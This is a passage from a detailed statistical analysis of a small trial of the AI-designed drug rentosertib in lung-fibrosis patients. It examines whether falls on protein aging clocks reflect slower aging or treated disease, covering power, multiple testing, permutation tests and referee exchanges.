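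Neither subtraction removes the effects of losing different kinds of patients from different groups, or of chance events such as two infections in the placebo group in the same week. Any effect the drug has on blood proteins also remains, whether or not it is related to aging.

Some clock builders also correct for age bias, the tendency, seen in ipfP3GPT, for predictions to be pulled toward the average age. Wen (2025) lists this correction among the choices that affect how age gaps should be interpreted, but it affects changes less than gaps. One common version subtracts an amount that depends only on real age. That amount barely changes in 12 weeks, so it cancels when the change is calculated. Another version rescales the predictions. If they rise by only 0.9 years per real year, it divides them by 0.9, and a three-year fall becomes 3.3 years.

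### A fall from baseline or a gap from placebo?

Press accounts give a range of about 2.7 to 3.5 years at week 4, but they differ on what it measures. The Rundown calls the figures "age reductions" in patients on 60 mg once daily, and TechSpot's *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* also describes reductions on that regimen. The Next Web instead writes that patients on 30 mg twice daily were that much younger "than expected", which could mean younger than patients on placebo or than their own real ages.

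The word "reductions" suggests changes from baseline rather than differences from placebo. The distinction may not matter much for the size of the effect, because placebo patients showed "little change or slight increases", according to TechSpot. If their readings rose by half a year, a three-year fall on the drug would be a 3.5-year difference from placebo.

Whether a change is tested against baseline or against placebo can determine whether it is statistically significant. Suppose a treated group of 11 falls by an average of three years, a placebo group of 11 does not change, and individual changes in both groups have a standard deviation of four years. A paired test, which compares the treated patients only with their own baselines, gives a p-value of about 0.03. Comparing the two groups gives about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, because the placebo average is uncertain too.

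Only a direct comparison between the drug and placebo groups uses the randomization. A significant fall in estimated biological age on the drug and a non-significant change on placebo do not show that the groups differ, because the estimate might have fallen nearly as far on placebo.

Zhavoronkov told the referees that the team could use either method and "choose one depending on the context". In his replies, he did not name the test behind each clock comparison or say whether the published figures in years are changes from baseline or differences from placebo. Six clocks, three regimens and three later visits make 54 comparisons. If the team had tested every group against its own baseline, it would probably have included placebo as a fourth group, for a total of 72. The 54 tests therefore probably compared the regimens with placebo, even if the figures in the headlines were changes from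 baseline.

### What groups of 11 can detect

The standard error of the difference between two groups measures how much that difference would vary if someone could repeat the trial many times with new patients. For two groups of n people whose changes have a standard deviation of s, it is:

standard error = s × √(2 ÷ n)

With 11 people per group and s = 4 years, the standard error is 4 × √(2 ÷ 11), or about 1.7 years. In a t-test, the usual way to compare two averages, a difference between groups this size is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 2.09 standard errors. That is about 3.6 years here, so a three-year gap would not be significant. If s were three years, the standard error would be about 1.3 years and a three-year gap would be significant.

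The last column below shows how often a trial of this size would get a significant result if the drug's true effect were three years:

| Standard deviation of changes | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gap | Chance of detecting a true 3-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.9 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 3 years | 1.3 | 2.7 | 61% |
| 4 years | 1.7 | 3.6 | 39% |
| 5 years | 2.1 | 4.4 | 27% |

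If the group with only nine people was the placebo group, every comparison was slightly less sensitive than this.

Statistically significant results from small trials also tend to overestimate the true effect. Suppose the true effect is two years and s is four. A comparison in the drug's favour would be significant only if chance pushed the observed gap to at least 3.6 years, which is 1.8 times the true effect.

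#### How much do readings vary between samples?

The right row of the table depends on how much a clock's reading varies when the same person gives blood twice. The accuracy of ProtAge puts a rough limit on this. Its errors in UK Biobank have a standard deviation of about 2.8 years. Part of each error is a lasting difference between people, which subtraction removes, and part is variation between samples. If r is the correlation between a person's errors at two visits, then:

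standard deviation of changes = 2.8 × √(2 × (1 − r))

If the errors in the two measurements were unrelated, r would be 0 and the changes would have a standard deviation of 4.0 years. The standard deviation would be 2.8 years with r = 0.5 and 1.8 years with r = 0.8. Four years is therefore close to the worst case for ProtAge in ordinary volunteers. Seriously ill patients could vary more, since flare-ups, infections and changes in medication all affect blood proteins.

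The noise in the mortality-trained OrganAge can be roughly estimated from Goeminne and colleagues' repeat samples, in which the risk score rose in 97% of people over about a decade. If the average rise was equivalent to ten years and individual rises followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about five years. This overstates the noise, because some of the spread must come from people whose health declined at different rates. Still, it suggests that this clock could need a larger shift in years than ProtAge does to reach significance.

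TechSpot contrasts the falls on the four age-trained clocks with the lack of significant changes on the other two, which implies that the falls were significant. If the smallest fall, 2.71 years, was a significant difference from placebo, the standard deviation of changes on that clock can't have been much more than three years. That would put it near the second row of the table, where the trial had a reasonable but far from certain chance of detecting a three-year effect.

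### The problem of 54 comparisons

At the usual 5% threshold, 54 comparisons of placebo with a drug that has no effect would produce an average of 2.7 significant results. The team therefore used q-values, which adjust each p-value for the number of tests, and counted results with q below 0.10. This threshold is meant to keep false positives to about 10% of the results called significant. Twenty-one comparisons passed, so about two of them may be false positives, and there is no way to tell which.

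Zhavoronkov does not specify how the team calculated the q-values. The standard way is the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which would work like this:

1. Sort the 54 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one its own limit, which is its position in the list × 0.10 ÷ 54. The limit is 0.0019 for the first, 0.0185 for the tenth and 0.039 for the 21st.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and call that result and all those before it significant.

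The threshold depends on the data. If only one comparison has a small p-value, it has to be below 0.0019 to count as significant. When many are small, the limit is looser, because many low p-values together are a sign of a real effect. With 21 significant results, the limit was 0.039, so q below 0.10 was about as strict in this dataset as an ordinary p-value below 0.04. Some of the 21 could be fairly weak results individually.

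The redundancy that a referee saw among the clocks also makes false positives cluster, because a chance change in one protein can distort the results of several clocks at once. Positive correlation of this kind does not usually invalidate the 10% average.

The trial's design makes the tests even less independent. All three regimens are compared with the same placebo patients, so if two of those patients were unwell at week 4, all 18 comparisons at that visit would favour the drug. If the placebo group's baseline readings happened to be a year too low, its changes at every later visit would look a year too high, and all 54 comparisons would shift in the drug's favour.

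### Shuffling the treatment labels

In reply, the team added a permutation test, which uses the trial's data to estimate how many significant results chance alone would produce given these correlations.

In the invented data from earlier, if the drug did nothing, patients A to F would have had the same changes whichever group they were in. The split into A, B and C against D, E and F would then be one of 20 equally likely ways to pick three people out of six. Putting A, C and E in the drug group also gives an effect of −4 years, and none of the other 18 splits gives a fall as large. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this favourable in 2 cases out of 20, or 10% of the time.

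With 42 patients there are far too many possible splits to try them all, so a computer tries a random selection. In this procedure, which Zhavoronkov calls "patient-level label shuffling", the treatment labels move between patients, while each patient's readings from every clock and visit stay together. The program then repeats the 54 comparisons and counts the significant ones. The shuffled data keep the real data's correlations between clocks and visits, and the three mock regimens still share one mock placebo group. This answers the referee's objection well, because nobody has to estimate how many independent tests the 54 comparisons amount to.

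The shuffled datasets averaged 0.15 significant results, compared with 21 in the real dataset. The team repeated the test without the six patients who had severe adverse events and reported consistent results.

This outcome also suggests that the team compared the clock results with placebo. About three-quarters of the 42 patients were on the drug, so the mock groups would also have consisted mostly of treated patients. If the team had tested each group against its own baseline, the mock groups' readings would still have fallen, and many shuffles would have produced significant results.

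#### Why the average is not enough

The 140-fold ratio between the 21 significant results and the shuffled average of 0.15 exaggerates the evidence. With no real effect, most shuffled datasets will have no significant results, because a result on its own needs a p-value below 0.0019 to be significant. If all 54 tests were independent, the Benjamini–Hochberg method would give an average of about 0.12 significant results, so the 0.15 mostly shows that the correction works as it should.

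The comparison with chance depends on how often a shuffled dataset had 21 or more significant results, and that depends on how the results were spread across the shuffles. Suppose the team ran 1,000 shuffles and found 150 significant results in total, an average of 0.15 per shuffle. If 150 shuffles had one result each, none came close to 21. If seven shuffles had 21 each, three had one, and 990 had none, the average would be the same, but seven of the 1,000 shuffles would match the real trial. The second pattern is more plausible when the clocks are correlated than when they are independent.

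Zhavoronkov gives the average in his replies but not the spread. The average still limits how bad the second pattern can be. Every shuffle with at least 21 significant results accounts for at least 21 of the 150, so there can be at most seven such shuffles. The p-value for the whole set of comparisons is therefore at most about 0.15 ÷ 21, or 0.7%, and could be much lower. This limit assumes that the team ran enough shuffles to estimate the average well, since a rare cluster of 30 or 40 significant results could easily be absent from the first hundred.

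The overall pattern is therefore strong evidence that the drug changed the clocks' readings in at least one treated group. The test does not show that all three regimens had an effect, or that any particular one of the 21 comparisons reflects a real effect.

One weakness of shuffling is that it treats the 42 patients as if they were the only people the investigators randomly assigned. If side effects led patients whose predicted ages were rising to drop out, the remaining groups could differ by more than chance even if the drug changed nobody's predicted age.

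The test also can't show what the drug changed. A drug that only reduced lung scarring could pass it as easily as one that slowed aging.

### Models for single proteins

The team also looked for individual proteins that changed with treatment, using linear mixed-effects models. These are regressions for data with several measurements per person. For one protein, the model is roughly:

protein level = constant + regimen + time + (regimen × time) + personal offset + random error

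The personal offset, which statisticians call a random intercept, lets each patient have a permanently higher or lower level of the protein. It does the same job as subtracting the baseline. The time term captures changes that all patients share, including those on placebo. The regimen × time term captures the extra change in patients on a particular regimen. The model therefore follows the same logic as the two subtractions, but it can also use data from all the visits at once.

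During peer review the team added age, sex and body mass index to the models, and the results hardly changed.

Adjusting for sex offers limited reassurance. A patient's sex is the same at every visit, so if it raises or lowers a protein level by a constant amount, the personal offset already accounts for this. When every patient has data from every visit, adding a term for such a constant effect does not change the estimated effect of treatment over time. Checking whether men and women respond differently, or whether heavier patients were changing faster anyway, would require a term for sex × time or body mass index × time. Zhavoronkov does not say in his replies whether the team included either. The team's separate search for a link between body mass index and the change in predicted age is a more useful check.

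When age was added to the models, only 14 proteins had levels significantly related to the patients' ages, and the drug affected just one of them, MXRA8. Goeminne and colleagues had found more than 2,300 age-related proteins in UK Biobank. Most of those relationships presumably exist in IPF patients too, but 42 people of fairly similar age are too few to detect them. For the same reason, rentosertib may affect proteins that showed no significant response to it in this trial.

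#### Time as a straight line or as separate visits

Another referee pointed out that the changes seemed to peak at week 4, which a model that assumes a linear change over time would describe badly. For example, a hypothetical protein might fall to 0.1 NPX below baseline at week 2 and 0.3 below at week 4, then recover to 0.1 below at week 12. The best straight line through those four points, including baseline, falls by only 0.05 NPX over the 12 weeks, so the model would almost miss the week 4 drop, which is six times as large.

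The team responded by adding an analysis that treated time as a categorical variable. This model estimates a separate average for each visit without assuming a particular path between them, but each estimate draws on less data. In this analysis, only 5% to 9% of the protein shifts were transient, meaning significant at an earlier visit but not at week 12. Zhavoronkov took this as a sign that the drug's effects on proteins were "largely durable" and that the way the clocks were built might explain why their readings partly returned toward baseline.

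The percentage only weakly supports that. The other 91% to 95% include shifts that became significant only at week 12, which cannot show that an earlier effect lasted. The calculation also counts every protein equally, whereas a clock gives some proteins much more weight than others. If a few heavily weighted proteins returned to their old levels, they could undo most of a fall in predicted age even while hundreds of others stayed at the levels the drug had produced.

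## What the six clocks showed, by dose and by week

On all six clocks, predicted ages fell in patients taking rentosertib, while in patients on placebo they changed little or rose slightly. The size of the shift depended on the clock, the regimen and the week. Only 21 of the 54 comparisons met the team's significance threshold.

### Results by regimen

Each regimen had 18 comparisons. Zhavoronkov told the referees that 9 were significant for 30 mg twice daily, 7 for 60 mg once daily and 5 for 30 mg once daily.

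The clearest results came at week 4. On 30 mg twice daily, five of the six clocks showed an effect at that visit. On 60 mg once daily, the four age-trained clocks did, but TechSpot reports no significant change on the two mortality-trained ones. If all nine of these effects passed the threshold, subtraction gives the rest of the table:

| Regimen | Significant comparisons (of 18) | At week 4 (of 6) | At weeks 2 and 12 together (of 12) |
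|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg twice daily | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 60 mg once daily | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 30 mg once daily | 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |

Across the first two regimens, 9 of 12 comparisons were significant at week 4, but only 7 of 24 were significant across the other two visits.

Only four of the six clocks are age-trained, so at least one of the five that showed an effect at 30 mg twice daily must be mortality-trained. On the age-trained clocks alone, 60 mg once daily did at least as well as 30 mg twice daily at week 4. The twice-daily dose therefore led at that visit only because of the mortality-trained clocks, at least one of which is probably noisier than ProtAge.

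Counting significant results is a crude way to rank regimens. If each group had 11 patients whose changes had a standard deviation of three years, a gap of 2.9 years from placebo would count as significant in this dataset, but a gap of 2.7 years would not. The differences between the counts could also be due to chance. If two regimens worked equally well and all the comparisons were independent, counts at least as far apart as 9 and 5 would occur about 30% of the time, and counts at least as far apart as 9 and 7 about 74%. Such differences are even more likely here because the clocks are correlated.

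The five significant results for 30 mg once daily are hard to explain. In an early reply, Zhavoronkov wrote that this regimen had a "negligible effect" on the patients' blood proteins and the least reliable effect on the clocks, "if any". But a referee of the same draft pointed out that some of the largest changes were in this group.

The clocks may have added up changes too small to detect in individual proteins. If 100 proteins each fell by 0.05 NPX, or about 3%, and each had a weight of 0.6 years per NPX unit, predicted age would fall by three years. Alternatively, a chance rise in the placebo group's readings may have made all three regimens look better than they were.

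The protein data make it unlikely that the placebo group explains the whole result. Öz reports that rentosertib altered the levels of 326 proteins, compared with two in the placebo group. This comparison somewhat favors the drug, because about three-quarters of the patients were taking it and small changes are easier to find in a larger group, but the difference is very large.

### Which group had the three-year falls?

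The most widely reported result is a fall of 2.71 to 3.46 years on the four age-trained clocks at week 4. Öz, The Rundown and TechSpot report it for the group on 60 mg once daily, but The Next Web reports it for the group on 30 mg twice daily.

The evidence favours 60 mg once daily as the group with the three-year falls. Three accounts against one is weak evidence, since all three could have relied on the same text. But The Rundown and TechSpot each describe 30 mg twice daily separately, as the regimen with the most consistent results, so they were not confusing the two. The mortality-trained clocks are better evidence. TechSpot reports no significant change on them in the group with the three-year falls. That matches what Zhavoronkov told referees about 60 mg once daily, and it does not fit 30 mg twice daily, where at least one of those clocks showed an effect.

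The Next Web's article is mistaken, probably because it pairs the right group for the largest effect with the other group's numbers. It describes the figures as the largest effect in the study, and a referee of an earlier draft wrote that the largest effects were at week 4 on 30 mg twice daily.

This would also explain the company's higher figures. According to The Next Web, Insilico's own summary gives roughly three to four years, and up to six on certain clocks. The company was probably describing 30 mg twice daily. The article treats these figures as the upper end of the same range, but that range stops at 3.46 years.

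Even so, the data can't show that one regimen lowered predicted age more than the other. If 3.46 years is a difference from placebo and changes have a standard deviation of three years, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 6.1 years. That range is too wide to distinguish 3.46 years from a result of four years in another group of 11.

The four age-trained clocks use the same blood samples and many of the same proteins, so they probably share much of their error, and their close agreement does not make the estimate more precise. With the same standard deviation, each clock's average fall from baseline in a group of 11 has a standard error of about 0.9 years. If their errors were independent, the four results would typically be spread over nearly two years, but they are within 0.75 years of one another.

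A six-year fall could also be less impressive than it sounds if it came from the mortality-trained OrganAge, whose scale is about three times as wide as ProtAge's.

According to Öz, some exploratory single-organ models showed much larger falls. Organ models use fewer proteins, so a change in one protein can move them further. There are also many organ models, and the largest of many results is usually partly luck. If a drug had no effect and a team used 11 independent organ clocks, each with a standard error of 1.7 years, the largest fall would average about 2.7 years.

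Öz adds that the researchers did not choose any one number as the overall effect. That was sensible, given how much the results differ between clocks and regimens.

### The fade after week 4

Accounts of what happened next differ somewhat. Öz describes a plateau after week 4. Referees who saw the drafts described many clocks moving back toward baseline, with predicted age rising on some. The Star's *Early data indicates an AI-generated drug could slow ageing* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says all six clocks showed reductions after 12 weeks.

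These descriptions can all be true, because if a group's predicted age falls by three years and then rises by one, it is still two years below baseline at week 12. The pattern may also differ between clocks. The Rundown also reports that the statistical evidence was weaker by week 12. Vadim Gladyshev, whose Harvard laboratory built OrganAge, told the New York Times that the study shows "very clearly, that predicted biological age can be reduced". That is a fair description of week 4, but the trial gives much less support for a lasting reduction.

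#### Adaptation or stress

In an early draft, the authors suggested that the body might be compensating for the drug, that responses might differ between cells, or that the drug itself might cause stress. When a referee asked whether continued treatment might be harmful, Zhavoronkov replied that the authors would acknowledge that possibility in the paper and call for studies of intermittent dosing. He also cited the TRIIM trial, which tested a different treatment, as a precedent for a rise after an initial fall.

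Another referee asked the team to look for signs of cellular stress at week 12. The team used gene set enrichment analysis, which ranks proteins by how much they changed and checks whether a known pathway's proteins cluster near one end of the list. They could score only 145 of 1,787 pathways because the Olink panel covers too few proteins from the rest. Only one of the relevant pathways, the cell's response to chemical stress, was among the 145.

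That pathway was significantly raised at week 12 in patients on 30 mg twice daily (q = 0.019), but did not change significantly in those on 60 mg once daily. The authors called the result inconclusive and left it out of the main text. It slightly supports the stress explanation for the twice-daily regimen. But the referee who asked for the test had noted that the effect faded on every regimen, so stress of this kind is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

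#### Limits of the clocks

The authors later attributed more of the result to the clocks themselves, because only 5% to 9% of the protein shifts were transient. Zhavoronkov reasoned that the clocks were trained on changes that accumulate over decades and might respond differently to a drug's short-lived effect.

However, a clock is a fixed formula, so if a reading rises between weeks 4 and 12, some of the clock's inputs must have changed. The team looked for the proteins that contributed most to the rise. Those proteins may have little to do with aging, and the clocks may give them too much weight, but then they may have made the fall at week 4 just as misleading. If clocks trained on slow aging respond unreliably to a drug, that casts as much doubt on the early fall as on the later rise.

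Öz mentions a related possibility, that the clocks had reached the limit of what they could detect in such a short study. That could explain why predicted ages stopped falling, but not why they rose again.

#### Noise, dropout or a temporary effect

One referee complained that the authors had not considered noise or dropout. Everyone in the analysis had completed the trial, so noise is the more plausible explanation. The largest of three readings tends to be partly due to chance. Suppose the drug lowered predicted age by a steady two years, with changes again having a standard deviation of three years. Because the three comparisons share a baseline, about half of their random error is the same at every visit. The largest reduction would still average about 2.8 years and the other two about 1.6, so a constant effect would appear to peak at one visit and be weaker at the others.

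If the peaks were only noise, three independent groups would all peak at the same visit one time in nine. The shared peak is therefore weak evidence that something real happened around week 4, and weaker still if the comparisons share a placebo group.

The same referee asked whether a drug that really modified aging should have "sustained or progressive effects with continued dosing". A drug that stopped aging completely would leave patients four weeks younger than those on placebo after four weeks and 12 weeks younger after 12, a tiny gap that would keep growing. A gap of three years that appears within a month and then shrinks looks more like a quick change in blood chemistry to which the body partly adjusts. A drug that reversed existing damage could in principle work that fast, but that would not explain why the damage began to return while patients were still taking it.

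The timing of the clock changes also fits poorly with the lung results. Another referee pointed out that the reported improvement in FVC among patients on 60 mg once daily came at week 12, when many clocks were already moving back.

### One dose or two

Patients who took 60 mg of rentosertib once daily had the best lung results, while those who took 30 mg twice daily had the most consistent clock results, even though both groups took the same total amount each day. When a referee objected that the effects did not increase with dose, Zhavoronkov agreed to call them "regimen-dependent" instead.

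The authors base their explanation on peak concentration, which was two to three times as high on 60 mg once daily as on either 30 mg regimen. In an earlier draft, they suggested that two smaller doses kept drug levels steadier and avoided surges that might affect other targets. In the revised paper, they suggested that the regimens might block different kinases to different degrees.

An invented example shows how this could work. When a drug binds an enzyme in the simplest way, the share it blocks is C ÷ (C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that blocks half of the enzyme. Let K be 1 for TNIK and 10 for some other kinase:

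| Peak concentration | TNIK blocked | Other kinase blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 29% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% |

Raising the peak drug concentration two and a half times adds little to the effect on TNIK, because TNIK is already mostly blocked, but it nearly doubles the effect on the other kinase. If blocking that kinase raised some of the proteins that clocks associate with age, a single large dose could partly cancel its benefit. This is plausible because rentosertib inhibited several other kinases at higher concentrations in laboratory tests.

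A low peak can't be the full explanation, because patients on 30 mg once daily also avoided the high peak and had the fewest significant results. The explanation needs a second condition, such as enough drug in the blood throughout the day, which only 30 mg twice daily would meet. With two conditions and three groups, almost any result is easy to explain. If 60 mg once daily had come first, for example, the authors could have credited its higher peak.

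A referee called the explanation "plausible but entirely post-hoc", because the authors had not predicted from TNIK's biology that dosing frequency would matter. The referee also said the same pattern could "equally reflect noise in an underpowered study". Zhavoronkov called this "a fair assessment", and the revised paper presents the explanation as a hypothesis to test.

Noise is the simpler explanation, since counts of 9 and 7 differ so little. Comparing patients on the same regimen would be a useful check. If high peaks weaken the effect, patients whose blood levels rose most after a dose should have smaller falls in predicted age than the others. A referee asked for the blood concentrations of the patients in this study, but the authors answered by citing the averages for each regimen from their earlier trial reports.

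### Adverse events and body weight

Illness during the trial could also have distorted the comparison. Inflammation from an adverse event can raise predicted age, which would hide a benefit in patients on the drug or exaggerate it in patients on placebo. Illness in the placebo group is the more serious problem because every regimen is compared with that group. If illness added six years each to the readings of two of the 11 placebo patients, all three regimens would look 1.1 years better.

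When the team removed the six patients with adverse events of grade 3 or higher, the pattern of significant results and the direction of the protein changes stayed the same. This makes it unlikely that a few very sick people produced the result. But the referee had recommended excluding patients with moderate events too, and the team kept them, so milder illnesses could still have affected some readings.

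The team tested for a link between body mass index and the change in predicted age using Spearman correlations, which compare how patients rank on two measures. Three of the 54 correlations had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for multiple testing (all q-values were above 0.25).

Zhavoronkov took this as "confirming" that body mass index made no substantial difference. With about 11 patients per regimen, however, a correlation has to be around 0.6 to reach even p = 0.05, and over 0.8 to survive correction on its own. The test therefore rules out a very strong link but would probably miss a moderate one.

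## Whether the shift shows slower aging or a treated lung disease

The permutation test is good evidence that rentosertib changed the clocks' readings. Showing that the drug slowed aging is much harder, because a drug that only treated IPF could change the readings in the same way. A referee for Nature Biotechnology called this "the central problem with the study".

### How treating a disease can lower predicted age

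Age-trained clocks rely on proteins whose levels differ between younger and older people. Older people are ill more often, so a protein that rises only with illness can look like a marker of age.

Suppose a study has 100 people aged 50 and 100 aged 70. Ten of the 50-year-olds and 30 of the 70-year-olds have a chronic inflammation that raises protein A, which otherwise stays the same throughout life. The 40 people with high A have an average age of 65, and the other 160 have an average age of 58.75. A clock that used only this protein would predict those two ages. If a drug cured one patient's inflammation, that patient's predicted age would fall by more than six years, even though A is linked to age only because older people are more likely to have the inflammation.

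The referee argued that IPF affects clocks in the same way as the inflammation in this example. This severe disease involves chronic inflammation, disturbed metabolism and cellular stress, all of which raise the ages that clocks predict. A drug that relieved them would make patients' blood look younger without affecting aging, so the referee called the results "entirely consistent with pure disease modification". Clocks trained on mortality have the same weakness, because making the illness less dangerous also lowers the predicted risk of death.

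Comparison with placebo can't show whether the shift reflects slower aging or a treated lung disease. Randomization helps to show that the drug caused a difference between the groups, but better lungs may be part of that difference. All 42 patients had IPF, so the study couldn't test whether the drug slows aging in people without the disease.

A worse possibility than either explanation is that the drug lowers predicted age by suppressing a protective response. The revised paper acknowledges that clocks may respond to the body's protective reactions as well as to harmful changes. If older people make more of a protein because it limits damage, a drug that suppresses it will make them appear younger on the clock but leave them less protected. Gizmodo's *Study Suggests AI-Generated Drug Could Slow Aging* mentions a similar warning from doctors that treatments aimed at indicators of aging could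 harm the body's ability to repair itself. This worry is reasonable for an antifibrotic because scarring is an excessive form of repair.

Rentosertib could still slow aging as well as treat the lungs. The argument that it does both is based on lung function, age trends in healthy people and markers of senescent cells.

### Did the patients with better lungs look younger?

If healthier lungs alone explained the lower predicted ages, the patients whose lungs improved most should also have had the largest falls in predicted age. But patients' changes in FVC correlated only weakly with their changes in predicted age. Zhavoronkov concluded in an early reply that better health "does not fully explain the anti-aging effect".

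This was the paper's main argument, but it did not convince the referee. FVC measures only one aspect of health. A patient's FVC could stay the same while a fall in inflammation throughout the body lowered their predicted age. FVC and predicted age could also change at different speeds. A drug might reduce the proteins that active scarring releases into the blood within weeks, long before lung stiffness changed.

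Random error also weakens correlations. If reliability is the share of the variation between patients that is not random error, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between changes in FVC and changes in the clock is 0.8, but half of the variation in each measure is noise. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. Changes in FVC would then seem to explain 16% of the variation in the clock changes (0.4²) instead of 64% (0.8²). That much noise is plausible in this trial. Two patients each had FVC readings before treatment that differed by more than 600 mL, about five times the average difference between 60 mg once daily and placebo at the end of the trial.

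The timing also makes the comparison harder. FVC was available only from the start and end of the trial, while the clocks shifted most at week 4. If the comparison used the week 4 readings, the final FVC measurement came eight weeks later, and if it used the week 12 readings, the shift had already faded on many clocks.

Zhavoronkov does not give the size of the correlation in his replies. With 42 patients, any estimate would be imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.3, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.55.

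A strong correlation between gains in FVC and falls in predicted age would not have distinguished slower aging from a treated lung disease either. If a drug slowed aging in every organ, the patients who responded best might well have had the largest changes in both.

#### The difference between regimens

The researchers also pointed out that 60 mg once daily, the best regimen for the lungs, did not produce the best results on the aging clocks. In an early draft, they took this as a sign that the drug's effects on aging were separate from its effects on fibrosis.

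The best support for this argument is that the mortality-trained clocks showed no effect in the group whose lungs improved most, but with so few patients, an effect could easily have gone undetected.

Zhavoronkov also wrote in the same early reply that a daily dose of 60 mg gave a stronger anti-aging signal and better clinical results. This pattern would be expected if the clocks were responding to the disease. After another referee asked for a stronger justification, the authors stopped presenting the difference between regimens as proof of separate mechanisms and called it "an informative biomarker observation".

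The study used StringDB, a database of known and predicted links between proteins, to look for a biological difference between the two regimens. It grouped the proteins changed by the drug into clusters that work together. Clusters involved in metabolism, including the processing of cholesterol and of glutathione, an antioxidant, appeared on 30 mg twice daily but not on 60 mg once daily.

The largest clusters in both groups were involved in immunity and in remodelling the material around cells, and Zhavoronkov attributed these to the drug's antifibrotic activity. The metabolic clusters may reflect a real difference between the regimens, but they are not specific to aging, since IPF also disturbs metabolism.

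### Did the drug reverse the age trends seen in UK Biobank?

The researchers next compared the drug's effects with normal aging. They used UK Biobank data to work out how each protein's level changes with age, then checked whether treatment had moved it in the opposite direction. According to The Next Web, the reference group was 55,319 people. Insilico used the same number of UK Biobank participants to train ipfP3GPT.

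In patients taking 30 mg of rentosertib twice daily, protein levels tended to change in the opposite direction from how they change with age. Zhavoronkov described this correlation as weak but statistically significant and reported it only for that regimen. According to The Next Web, the placebo group's proteins shifted in the direction of normal aging.

Statistical significance means little here because there are so many proteins. If the analysis included all 2,841, a correlation of just 0.05 would give a p-value of about 0.008, even though age trends would explain only 0.25% of the variation in the drug's effects. That p-value is also valid only if the proteins are independent. The measurements come from about 11 treated patients, and many of the proteins rise and fall together, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates.

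#### A drug that only treats IPF could pass this test

The invented example below shows what could happen if a drug reversed a quarter of each change that IPF causes and did nothing else. All figures are in NPX.

| Protein | Change per decade of age | Change caused by IPF | Change on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +1.0 | −0.25 |
| B | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| D | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

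The correlation between the age trends and the drug's effects is −0.55, so the drug appears to oppose aging. This pattern appears only because A rises, and D falls, with both age and IPF.

Protein B rises with age but not with IPF, so if a drug lowered B and many proteins like it, treatment of the disease would be a poor explanation for the change. Finding such proteins requires data on how IPF changes each protein on the panel, and Zhavoronkov told referees that suitable data on lung disease were rare.

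The referee also noted that UK Biobank participants are generally healthy, whereas IPF patients have abnormal protein levels across the proteome. If a protein is high in a healthy 75-year-old because of age but high in a 60-year-old patient because of scarring, lowering it in the patient does not reverse aging.

#### The drift on placebo

The placebo group's drift is weak evidence that the drug reversed an aging process that continued in untreated patients, because 12 weeks of aging would change protein levels too little to detect in a group of about ten people. A protein that rises by 0.3 NPX per decade would rise by about 0.007 NPX, or 0.5%, in 12 weeks. Measuring thousands of proteins would not help much when they share the same noise.

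If the drift in the placebo group was real, most of it probably came from worsening IPF. In that case, IPF looks like aging in this comparison, and a drug that slowed the disease would appear to slow aging. The placebo result therefore fits the referee's objection at least as well as the hypothesis that rentosertib slows aging.

#### How independent is this evidence?

Zhavoronkov called the comparison "complementary and non-circular" because it does not depend on which proteins the clocks use. This is partly right, since the comparison can include every protein on the panel, so a few proteins that the clocks weight heavily can't produce the whole result.

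But in at least three of the four age-trained clocks, the relationship between proteins and age comes from the same population, the UK Biobank. When one of these clocks gives a lower predicted age, some of its proteins must have moved toward levels typical of younger UK Biobank participants. The comparison is therefore a useful check on the clocks' arithmetic, but not a separate measurement of aging.

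### Did the drug suppress senescent cells?

Senescent cells accumulate with age and release inflammatory proteins. A senomorphic drug suppresses these proteins without killing the cells. If rentosertib did this throughout the body, it could plausibly slow aging.

Insilico had already tested rentosertib as a senomorphic drug in laboratory experiments led by Qiuqiong Tang, a biologist at the company, according to ICAA's *Insilico unveils a robotics lab driven study highlighting TNIK inhibition* (2025). The trial paper cites this work as showing that the drug can prevent cultured IMR-90 cells from becoming senescent.

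IMR-90 cells are human lung fibroblasts, the same type of cell that produces scar tissue in IPF. ICAA describes TNIK as controlling signals involved in both senescence and fibrosis. So although the experiments make an effect on senescence more plausible, they can't show that it is separate from the drug's effect on scarring, or that it occurs outside the lungs.

#### The protein sets

The researchers used gene set enrichment analysis to look for the same effect in patients. They found that sets of proteins linked to senescence fell on treatment and rose on placebo.

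Researchers derived one of these sets, SenMayo, from gene activity in bone biopsies. A referee at Nature, which had considered the paper first, said nobody had validated it for proteins in serum. Gene activity predicts protein levels imperfectly, and a protein in the blood may come from many organs, so a fall in a SenMayo protein could reflect fewer senescent cells, less active immune cells or slower scarring.

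Zhavoronkov replied that researchers often apply senescence markers across tissues, and that the team chose SenMayo because the earlier laboratory study had used it. The team also added gene sets from CellAge, a database of genes that promote or prevent senescence in various settings. The Nature Biotechnology referee who had raised the central objection accepted this as "a pragmatic approach given available tools".

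Using several sets makes the result less likely to depend on a peculiarity of SenMayo, but it does not show where the proteins came from. Öz notes that IPF involves inflammation, cell damage and faulty tissue repair, which also occur in aging. If scarred lungs contain senescent cells, a drug that acted only in the lungs could lower the same proteins in the blood.

Lung biopsies could have shown whether treated patients had fewer senescent cells. A Nature referee asked for evidence from tissue, but Zhavoronkov replied that the trial's design ruled out collecting samples afterwards. He added that the enrichment analysis was only supporting evidence and that the main findings came from the clocks. That is a fair description, so the senescence results can't make up for the clocks' inability to separate aging from disease.

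Another referee asked the authors to write that their results were "consistent with" senomorphic activity in humans rather than that they "confirm" it, and the authors agreed.

### The overlap analysis that the authors withdrew

An early draft included a figure comparing three lists of proteins: those rentosertib changed, those the clocks used, and known markers of fibrosis. The changed proteins overlapped much more with the clocks' inputs than with the fibrosis markers. The draft presented this as evidence that the drug acted on aging and not just on fibrosis.

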